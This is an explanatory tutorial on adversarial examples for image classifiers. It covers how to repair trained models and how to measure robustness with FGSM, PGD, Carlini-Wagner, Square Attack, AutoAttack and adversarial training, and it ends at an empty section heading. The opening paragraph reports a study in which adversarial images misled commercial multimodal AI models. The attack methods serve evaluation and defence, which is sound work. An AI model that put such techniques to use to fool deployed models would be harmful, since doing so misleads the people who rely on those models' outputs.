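# Repairing trained image classifiers against adversarial examples, and testing whether the repair holds

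## What adversarial examples are and what a repair is meant to change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Most research concerns images. A classifier may label nearly every ordinary test image correctly and still fail when an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts that a person would overlook or disregard. Researchers have known of this weakness since 2013, and current systems still have it. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used techniques more than a decade old to mislead GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other commercial models that interpret images.

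The best-known remedy is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on new adversarial examples generated as its weights change. Post-hoc repair instead starts with a trained classifier and changes its weights, or adds components around it, without retraining it from scratch. Claims of success are hard to judge because a repair can correct the adversarial examples its designers already had and leave many others nearby.

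### The classifier and its data

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel (red, green, blue) for a colour image. The classifier is a function that turns this list into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. In a neural network, the function consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. Many networks then apply the ReLU function (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive results and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, inputs of 0.4 and 0.9 give 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.4, so it outputs 0.4. Inputs of 0.1 and 0.9 give −0.2, so it outputs 0. Training adjusts the weights and biases step by step to reduce a loss,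 a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct labels.

A ReLU network is a linear function of the pixels as long as the same neurons stay above zero. When a neuron switches on or off, a different linear function applies, so the input space divides into linear regions. Changing a single weight changes both the function within a region and the region's border. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gives an example with a one-input network, where raising one weight from 1 to 2 alters the slope of the output in one region and moves that region's border from 1 to 0.5. This double effect is a large part of why it is hard to calculate which weights to change.

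Most experiments on repair draw on two public datasets. The first, MNIST, contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the classifier receives 784 numbers. Pixel values run from 0 (white background) to 255 (black ink), and researchers usually divide them by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. According to *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, the first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so a robustness figure computed on "the first 1,000 test images" may be higher than one computed on the full test set.

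CIFAR-10 is the harder of the two. It contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky, one of its creators, divides them into 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. Each pixel has three colour values, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers.

### How researchers found adversarial examples, and how they explain them

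Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image x and a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that made the classifier assign l to x + r while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. An exact search is infeasible, so they used an approximate one. It succeeded for every image they tried, in every network they studied.

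In their MNIST measurements, adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and a test error of 1.64%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused 5% errors. A classifier can therefore pass tests with random noise and still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack.

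Szegedy and colleagues also found that some adversarial examples transfer, meaning that examples made against one network fool another. Examples made against a network with layers of 200 neurons fooled a network with layers of 100 neurons 20.3% of the time, while those made against the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. These examples used the smallest change that worked, so they barely fooled even the network they were made against. The larger network classified more than nine in ten of the smaller one's adversarial examples correctly without any repair. A repaired model may likewise resist recorded adversarial examples (a fixed set made against the model before its repair) only because its weights have changed.

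*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the large effects of such small changes to nearly linear behaviour in a space of many dimensions. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum over n pixels, with weights of average magnitude m. The attacker raises each pixel by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative. Every change increases the sum, by ε·m·n in total. With 784 pixels, an average magnitude of 0.05 and a change of 0.1 per pixel, the sum grows by about 3.9. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with the same average magnitude and the same change per value, the sum would grow by about 15.4. Random noise does far less damage because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel.

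The calculation is exact for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and changes of 0.25 per pixel raised that rate to 99%. The same method, applied to the slope of the loss, made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Researchers dispute whether the linear explanation fully applies to deep networks. The explanation predicts that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in the same linear region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found them in different regions, with more region borders along the attack direction than along a random one. This is evidence against strict linearity, but a weaker version could still hold, because a function can increase steadily along a path that crosses many borders.

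A newer proposal is that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), ordinary images activate few features at a time, which keeps the interference small, but an attacker can activate combinations that natural images never produce. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) claims only that superposition is at least one of the causes. Because researchers don't agree on the cause, they have no agreed list of faulty weights to repair.

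### How large a change the attacker may make

A claim of robustness means little without a stated limit on how much the attacker may change the image. The usual measure is a norm, a single number for the size of the whole change. Suppose four pixels have the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and the attacker changes them to 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.0. The individual changes are 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0.1.

- The L-infinity norm is the largest individual change, here 0.1.
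- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, here √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01), or about 0.17.
- The L0 norm is the number of values changed, here 3.

The choice of norm matters more on a full image. If an attacker changes all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1, the L-infinity norm of the change is 0.1 and the L2 norm is 2.8. If the attacker changes only one pixel, from white to black, both norms are 1. The single-pixel change is therefore larger under L-infinity but smaller under L2, so a repair that holds under one norm may fail under another.

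The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the stated norm. The usual L-infinity budgets are 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) trained and tested networks at these values. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, kept 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and added a separate ranking with an L2 budget of 0.5.

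On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 lets a colour value of 128 move anywhere between 120 and 136, about 3% of the full range in either direction, and the photograph looks almost the same. The MNIST budget of 0.3 can visibly turn the white background a patchy light grey. The justification is that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and people can still read the digit easily. This justification is weaker above 0.3, where *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the distortion is clearly perceptible and that adversarial training by the method of Mądry and colleagues no longer succeeds. Above 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so the task no longer makes sense.

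Budgets of this kind exclude many attacks, such as rotated images and stickers on real objects. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that these budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them because a model that fails under such a simple, well-defined budget will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. A model that withstands every attack within the budget may still fail under those conditions.

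### What the attacker knows, and what to count

The threat model states the limits on the attacker, including the budget, the goal and what the attacker knows. The goal may be to cause any wrong label or a particular one. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker knows less and may only be able to submit images and observe the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators assume a white-box attacker, following the security principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. Robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold. If the classifier has been repaired, a white-box attacker also knows about the repair.

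Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under every change the budget allows. Write F(x) for the label that the classifier assigns to image x, and take N test images x₁, …, x_N with correct labels y₁, …, y_N. Then

robust accuracy(ε) = (1/N) × the number of images i for which F(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

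One successful change is enough to remove an image from the count, so an exact figure requires ruling out every possible change to each image. There are far too many to try, and Croce and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is intractable in general. Evaluators therefore look for upper and lower bounds on the figure.

Suppose that a classifier labels 9,900 of 10,000 test images correctly and that an attack finds adversarial examples for 6,000 of these. Robust accuracy is then at most 39%, and a better attack might lower that figure. If a mathematical proof also rules out any successful change for 2,000 of the images, certified accuracy is 20%, and robust accuracy lies between 20% and 39%. Most published figures are upper bounds, so a weak attack makes them look better than they should. Mądry and colleagues report that a simple one-step attack cut an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy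 from 99.2% to 6.4%, which is also an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

### Three things that "repair" can mean

Authors use the word "repair" for aims that differ widely in difficulty.

The most modest aim is to correct a list of known inputs. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a toy network that has two inputs and two classes. The network classifies the input [0.0, 1.0] correctly but fails on [0.6, 1.0], which stands for an adversarial version of it. Changing one weight in the last layer from 1.5 to 1.6 corrects the failure. However, the two class scores are now close, at 5.95 and 5.91, and the repair does not require neighbouring inputs such as [0.61, 1.0] to be classified correctly.

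A more ambitious aim is to correct every input in a region. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe an MNIST network with 96.5% accuracy on clean digits and 20% on digits obscured by artificial fog. A straight line of images with increasing fog connects a clean digit to its foggy version, and their method can guarantee the correct label for all of the infinitely many images on that line. How far this guarantee can extend depends on the shape of the region, because the method needs the network's linear regions. They can compute these quickly along lines in large networks and across planes in medium-sized ones, but an L-infinity budget of 0.3 around an MNIST digit allows changes in 784 dimensions rather than one or two.

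The hardest aim is to raise robust accuracy on images that played no part in the repair. Users who fear attacks need this, since an attacker will not be limited to the inputs used in the repair. Usman and colleagues name robustness as one of three uses for their method and report a gain of 10.40 percentage points on adversarial data. Such a figure measures accuracy on particular adversarial inputs. It can differ greatly from robust accuracy, which covers every permitted change.

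### Why repair a classifier instead of retraining it

The obvious reason to repair a classifier rather than retrain it is that training can take a long time. SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights and biases, is small by current standards, but Sotoudeh and Thakur say it takes days or weeks to train. The original training data may also be unavailable because they are private medical records, privacy rules required the owner to delete them, or somebody lost them.

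The remaining reason is to keep what already works. Retraining can change the model's behaviour anywhere, so users who have tested and approved the old model would have to test the new one from the beginning. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of newly found failures, avoids the need for the old data but risks drawdown, in which the model loses accuracy on inputs it handled correctly before. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore ask that a repair correct the listed inputs, carry over to similar ones, leave the model's behaviour on dissimilar inputs unchanged, and run efficiently.

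Some of these reasons are weaker for MNIST and CIFAR-10, since both datasets are free to download and an MNIST network is small enough to retrain with little computing time. Researchers use these datasets to test repairs meant for cases where retraining is not an option. A user who has the training data and the computing time should compare any proposed repair with what adversarial training would achieve on the same model.

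## Measuring robustness before the repair

Users can judge a repair only if they know how robust the classifier was before it. They need to attack the original model, then attack the repaired one under the same conditions. They must not use the test images in the repair, since a model can learn to handle particular images without becoming more robust on others.

Every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the baseline depends on how well the attack works. The gain from a repair will look too small if the attack is too weak for the original model, and too large if it is too weak for the repaired one. Evaluators therefore combine several attacks that search for adversarial examples in different ways.

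### One step along the gradient

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This is a list with one number per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Software computes it with one pass forward and one pass backward through the network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the sign of each number:

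x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights of the network, L the loss and ε the budget. Suppose three pixels have the values 0.20, 0.50 and 0.95, their gradients are 0.003, −0.8 and 0.01, and ε is 0.1. FGSM moves them to 0.30, 0.40 and 1.05, and the attacker then clips the last value to 1, the maximum pixel value. The first pixel moves as far as the second although its gradient is tiny, because an L-infinity budget limits only the largest change.

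FGSM is fast, but it assumes that the loss rises linearly up to the edge of the budget. When the loss curves, the single step can miss adversarial examples closer to the image or in a slightly different direction. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with large budgets and found that the networks adapted to those examples and had no robustness against a multi-step attack. A high score under FGSM is therefore little evidence of robustness, although a low score does prove that a model is weak.

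### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient step and corrects the result each time it leaves the budget:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size α is usually much smaller than ε, and Π stands for the correction, or projection. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. It adds a random change within the budget to the original image. This is the random start.
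2. It computes the gradient at the current image and moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It returns each pixel that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Under L-infinity, this range runs from x − ε to x + ε and may not go below 0 or above 1.
4. It repeats the second and third steps a fixed number of times.
5. It begins again from another random start. The attack has succeeded if any of these restarts produces a wrong label.

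If a pixel has the value 0.50, the budget is 0.10 and the step size is 0.04, a random start might put the pixel at 0.53. Two upward steps take it to 0.57 and 0.61, and the projection returns it to 0.60. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step takes the pixel down to 0.56. FGSM can't change direction like this because it takes only one step. Under an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole change instead of treating pixels separately. With a budget of 0.5, it multiplies every value in a change of length 0.8 by 0.625, which keeps the direction the same.

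Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained MNIST network with a budget of 0.3 and varied the effort:

| Attack | Steps | Restarts | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | none | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The network is the same in every row, yet its error rate under attack rises from 4.4% to 10.7%. The paper also describes PGD runs from 100,000 random starts on single images, which ended at points far apart but with very similar losses. From this, it conjectures that a network which resists PGD will resist every other attack that uses only gradients. Later tests with other loss functions and step sizes, described below, found that ordinary PGD had greatly overestimated the accuracy under attack of many published models.

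### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and try to raise the loss. Carlini and Wagner's attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Its L2 version minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

The first term is the squared size of the change. The second measures how far the classifier still is from the mistake that the attacker wants. If t is the wrong class the attacker aims at and Zᵢ is the score of class i, then

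f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

This value is positive as long as another class has a higher score than t. With κ = 0, the attack gains nothing by raising the score of t once it equals the highest score among the other classes. With a larger κ, the attack continues until t leads by κ, which produces more confident mistakes. An attacker who wants any wrong label can instead use the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong classes, as the library *Torchattacks* (2020) does.

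The attack keeps pixel values valid by writing the altered image as x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1). Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every choice of w gives pixels between 0 and 1, and an optimiser can adjust w without any projection. If the constant c is too small, the image hardly changes and keeps its label. Too large a value changes the image more than necessary, so the implementation in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) uses binary search to find the smallest c that works.

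The result is one distance per image, which the evaluator can convert into robust accuracy for any budget. Suppose the smallest changes found for four correctly classified images measure 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the first two images fail, so robust accuracy is at most 50%. With a budget of 1.0, it is at most 25%. The true values may be lower because the search may miss a smaller change.

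The attack became well known for breaking a defence called defensive distillation. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) recount in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that the defence had supposedly cut the success rate of attacks to 0.5%, but that Carlini and Wagner succeeded in 100% of cases.

However, "CW" in a results table can mean something else. Mądry and colleagues used it for PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss function and a fixed budget. The MNIST network above kept 94.0% accuracy after 40 steps of this version, slightly more than under ordinary PGD. Researchers reporting a baseline should therefore specify whether "CW" means the whole attack or only its loss.

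### Random squares instead of gradients

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, developed an attack that needs only the scores the classifier returns. Each submission of an image is a query. The attack tries to lower the margin

L(x′) = f_y(x′) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x′)

which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of a wrong class, as *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) writes it. A negative margin means that the classifier has made a mistake.

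At each step the attack picks a square patch at a random position and alters its pixels. It then queries the classifier and keeps the new patch only if the margin has fallen. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so early steps change large areas and later ones make fine corrections. According to *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022), every step uses the full perturbation budget, so the search doesn't use queries on smaller changes.

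Square Attack is useful in a baseline because gradient masking can't affect it. Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but a model's gradients don't lead an attack to them. But Square Attack is slow because the attacker learns from each query only whether one random patch helped.

### AutoAttack

PGD leaves the evaluator to choose a step size and a loss function, and a poor choice makes the model look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, fixed these choices in advance and combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack:

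- APGD-CE, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the usual cross-entropy loss and one run of 100 steps;
- targeted APGD-DLR, the same method with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn with 100 steps each;
- targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the border between the correct class and a target class, again with nine targets and 100 steps each;
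- Square Attack, with one run of 5,000 queries.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class. Croce and colleagues explain that the software runs the attacks in sequence and applies each one only to images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. An image that withstands every attack has been through 1,900 steps of gradient-based search and 5,000 queries. An undefended model usually takes far less time to test because the early attacks succeed on most images.

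#### How APGD sets its step size

APGD begins with a step size of 2ε, which can carry a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. Each update also keeps part of the previous movement, with a weight of 0.25, so that the search does not swing about too much. At set checkpoints the algorithm decides whether to halve the step size. With pⱼ as the share of steps completed at checkpoint j, the schedule is

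p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22, pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06)

For a run of 100 steps, this puts the checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The algorithm halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At step 22, for example, it halves the step size if 16 or fewer steps raised the loss. It also halves the step size if it did not do so at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since then. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far. The large early steps let the search explore the whole budget, and the smaller later steps refine the best image.

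Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average improvement was small, with accuracy at 54.84% under the strongest PGD version and 54.00% under APGD. Switching to the DLR loss had more effect, reducing these averages to 50.47% and 48.53%.

#### Why the loss function matters

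Cross-entropy loss first converts the class scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and CE = −log p_y

Its gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

If the classifier is almost certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1 and all other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the gradient is close to 0. With scores of 3, 1 and 0, where the first belongs to the correct class, that class has a probability of about 0.84 and the gradient is useful. Multiplying all scores by 100 doesn't change the predicted label for any image, so the true robust accuracy stays the same. But the second class now has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the number format networks normally use. The computer rounds it to zero, the gradient becomes exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

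The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids this problem. "Logits" is another word for the class scores. With z₍₁₎ as the highest score and z₍₃₎ as the third highest, the loss is

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

For the scores 3, 1 and 0, this gives −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0) = −2/3. For 300, 100 and 0, it gives −200/300, again −2/3. Adding the same number to all scores changes nothing either, because both the numerator and the denominator are differences. The loss becomes positive only when the classifier makes a mistake. The targeted version replaces the highest wrong score with the score of the target class t and uses a slightly different denominator:

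targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

This problem occurs in published models. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues with 81.30% clean accuracy. APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 79.67%, while targeted APGD-DLR reduced it to 41.16%. In a separate test, ordinary PGD became much more effective after Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by a constant.

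### Counting an image only if it survives every attack

An attacker can try any method, so an image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly without an attack and under every attack in the test. Evaluators need to check this image by image, because the accuracy percentages for separate attacks do not show which images failed.

Suppose a classifier labels ten images correctly, and attacks A and B each fool it on four of them. In this table, ✓ marks a correct label and ✗ a mistake:

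| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| Both | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 20% |

The classifier labels only images 9 and 10 correctly under both attacks, so its robust accuracy is at most 20%. If both attacks had fooled it on the same four images, the combined figure would have been 60%. Averaging the accuracies under the two attacks gives 60% in either case. Croce and colleagues list such averaging among the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark of attacks and defences.

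Real attacks overlap more than those in the example. For one CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's test, targeted APGD-DLR left 33.61% accuracy and FAB left 31.19%, while the whole package left 29.35%. Combining attacks helps the evaluator mainly when one attack fails completely. On a network with a discontinuous activation function, FAB found no adversarial examples, so accuracy stayed at its clean value of 79.28%, but Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

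### What the new tests of published defences found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without adapting it to any of them. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One MNIST model fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. For the one model where AutoAttack didn't give a lower value, it came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which had taken much more computation to obtain, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Croce and Hein also tested six randomised classifiers, whose output varies from run to run. They tested three of these at two perturbation sizes, and all nine results were lower than reported.

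The 49 models are not a random sample, since several authors did not reply or could not supply their models. But most came from papers at leading conferences, and some of their authors had tried to follow published evaluation guidelines. A robustness figure from a defence's designers is therefore a weak basis for comparison until someone else has run a standard test.

No single attack was strongest on every model. Targeted APGD-DLR was usually strongest on CIFAR-10 and was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model, while APGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind. On MNIST, Square Attack gave the lowest robust accuracy for eight of the nine models and tied for the lowest on the ninth. An evaluator who skips it on MNIST to save time may overestimate robustness by several points.

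### Settings to fix and report

The evaluator should choose and record the settings before the first attack, because changing any of them can raise the measured robustness even if the model stays the same.

The perturbation budget has the most direct effect on measured accuracy. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a randomised CIFAR-10 classifier and measured 6.36% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 42.55% at 4/255. The pixel scale also matters. Many programs normalise each colour channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation before the image enters the network. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and the evaluator applies a budget of 8/255 to the normalised values, the budget in the original pixel values is only 2/255. Evaluators should therefore state the norm and pixel scale with the budget.

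An attack with too few steps ends its search too early. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues measured 50.0% accuracy after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. How far the search can reach also depends on the step size. With a budget of 0.3, a pixel's permitted range can be 0.6 wide, but 40 steps of 0.01 move it by at most 0.4, so a pixel that starts at one end can't reach the other. Steps that are too large may jump over adversarial examples.

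Restarts help when an attack's success depends on where it starts. For the network with the discontinuous activation function, AutoAttack left 18.50% accuracy. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. The original and repaired models should get the same number of restarts, and more are worthwhile if the first few keep finding new failures.

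Robust accuracy is imprecise when measured on few images. If it is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points for 100 random images, 3 points for 1,000 and 1 point for 10,000. Testing the original and repaired models on different sets of 100 images could easily make a repair that adds no robustness appear to gain 5 points. Using the same images for both models reduces this risk, and using the whole test set removes the choice of images. The denominator should include images that the model gets wrong without an attack. If the model classifies 8,000 of 10,000 images correctly before the attack and still classifies 5,000 of those correctly under attack, its robust accuracy is 50%, not the 62.5% that comes from dividing by 8,000.

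The choice of loss function alone can determine whether a model appears robust. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's test had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0% under targeted APGD-DLR. Evaluators who can run only PGD should use at least these two losses and apply the per-image rule to the results.

A useful record also lists the outcome of each attack on each image, so the evaluator can later see which images the repair corrected and which it harmed. The evaluator may keep the adversarial images too, but testing the repaired model on them can't replace running a new attack on it.

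### What an ordinary model usually scores

An undefended classifier's accuracy normally falls to near zero at the usual attack budgets. FGSM alone reduced an ordinary MNIST network to 6.4%, and stronger attacks remove most of what remains. Khan and colleagues report that MNIST networks trained without their robustness constraint "essentially collapse" under PGD at a budget of 0.20, well below the usual 0.3. Their best constrained model kept about 52.9% accuracy.

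If baseline robust accuracy is near zero, the evaluator should also test smaller perturbation budgets, such as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on MNIST and 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 on CIFAR-10. A modest repair may make the model more resistant to these smaller changes even if it still scores zero at the full budget, and testing only the full budget would miss that improvement.

If an undefended model keeps much of its accuracy under attack, the attack is the first thing to check. In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) attacked ordinary networks with budgets from 0.001 to 0.5 and reported only the lowest and highest accuracy for each attack. For one network on MNIST, the lowest accuracy was 10.22% under FGSM but 69.62% under PGD, although PGD with enough small steps should reduce accuracy at least about as much as FGSM. A budget of 0.5 on the usual scale from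 0 to 1 also allows every image to be turned into the uniform grey square mentioned earlier, and any label the classifier gives that square is right for only about one digit in ten. If they used this scale, their PGD attack missed adversarial examples that can be found without a gradient. They do not report the attack's number of steps, step size or restarts, so readers can't determine why it missed them.

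### RobustBench and current practice

Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack themselves, at fixed budgets, on every RobustBench model instead of accepting the designers' figures. If another attack finds a lower robust accuracy, the ranking shows that value as well. A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model. Designers who have not yet supplied the model can temporarily submit their own AutoAttack results, which the ranking marks as unverified.

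The classifier must also satisfy three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the image must not be zero in general.
- It must always return the same output for the same image.
- It must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying an image.

Standard attacks often fail against models that break these rules, even when the models are no more robust. A repair that only changes the weights of an ordinary network will usually meet all three rules. A repair that adds random noise or searches for a cleaner version of each image breaks the second or third, so a standard AutoAttack score is much weaker evidence of its robustness. Such repairs need adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence.

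AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack has no access to the weights and should rarely succeed where attacks with access fail. The warning therefore suggests that the gradients are misleading. It is probably less informative on MNIST, where Square Attack often did better than each gradient-based attack even on adversarially trained models. RobustBench ranks models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs), but not on MNIST.

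This approach was still the main reference in 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness and notes that its evaluations use AutoAttack. Not every new paper follows this approach. Khan and colleagues describe AutoAttack but evaluate their own models with FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

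*VanillaBench* also criticises RobustBench for ranking only robust models, so readers can't see how much clean accuracy those models have lost compared with ordinary ones. Someone repairing a classifier already has the ordinary model and should record its clean accuracy on the full test set alongside the AutoAttack result.

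## What retraining achieves, as the standard of comparison

Adversarial training is the standard for judging a repair, because the robustness it adds has held up when other researchers attacked the models. It starts from untrained weights, needs many times the computation of ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat. A repair that needs much less computation may be worth having even if it adds less robustness, but users have to know how much robustness they would give up.

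### Training against an attacker

Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as a problem with a minimum outside and a maximum inside:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ that raises the loss L most. The trainer then looks for weights θ that minimize the average (E) of this worst-case loss over images x and their labels y, which is the outer part. Ordinary training also minimizes the average loss, but without the inner maximum.

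PGD supplies an approximate answer to the inner problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use attack settings that are common for CIFAR-10. With these settings, a training step runs as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of training images, for example 1,024, and adds a random change of at most 8/255 to each.
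2. It runs ten PGD steps of size 2/255 against the current weights, which stay fixed during the attack.
3. It computes the loss on the altered images and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
4. It moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then discards the altered images.

After each update, adversarial retraining attacks the new weights to generate adversarial examples for the next batch. Fine-tuning on recorded adversarial examples keeps using the same examples as the model changes.

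A classifier of two-pixel images shows the effect of one update. Suppose it computes the score 2x₁ − x₂, and a positive score is correct for the image (0.6, 0.5), which scores 0.7. If each pixel can change by at most 0.1, the worst permitted image is (0.5, 0.6), which scores 0.4. With the loss log(1 + e^(−score)) and a learning rate of 1, an update on this altered image changes the weights to about 2.20 and −0.76. The worst permitted image then scores 0.64. An ordinary update on the unaltered image would have raised that score only to 0.60.

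Mądry and colleagues justify the update with Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the loss at the worst image. The theorem applies only if the attack has found that image, which PGD can't guarantee, and if the function is smoother than a ReLU network. They therefore rely on experiments to argue that the method works in practice.

The repeated attack accounts for most of the computation in retraining. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step.

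Longer training can also make a network less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this for a ResNet-18, a small image network, trained with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy on test images jumped after the first cut in the learning rate, at the 100th pass through the training set, and then fell as training continued. Researchers call this robust overfitting. A common precaution is to hold back some training images, attack them after every pass, and keep the weights that classify the attacked images most accurately.

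### What TRADES changes

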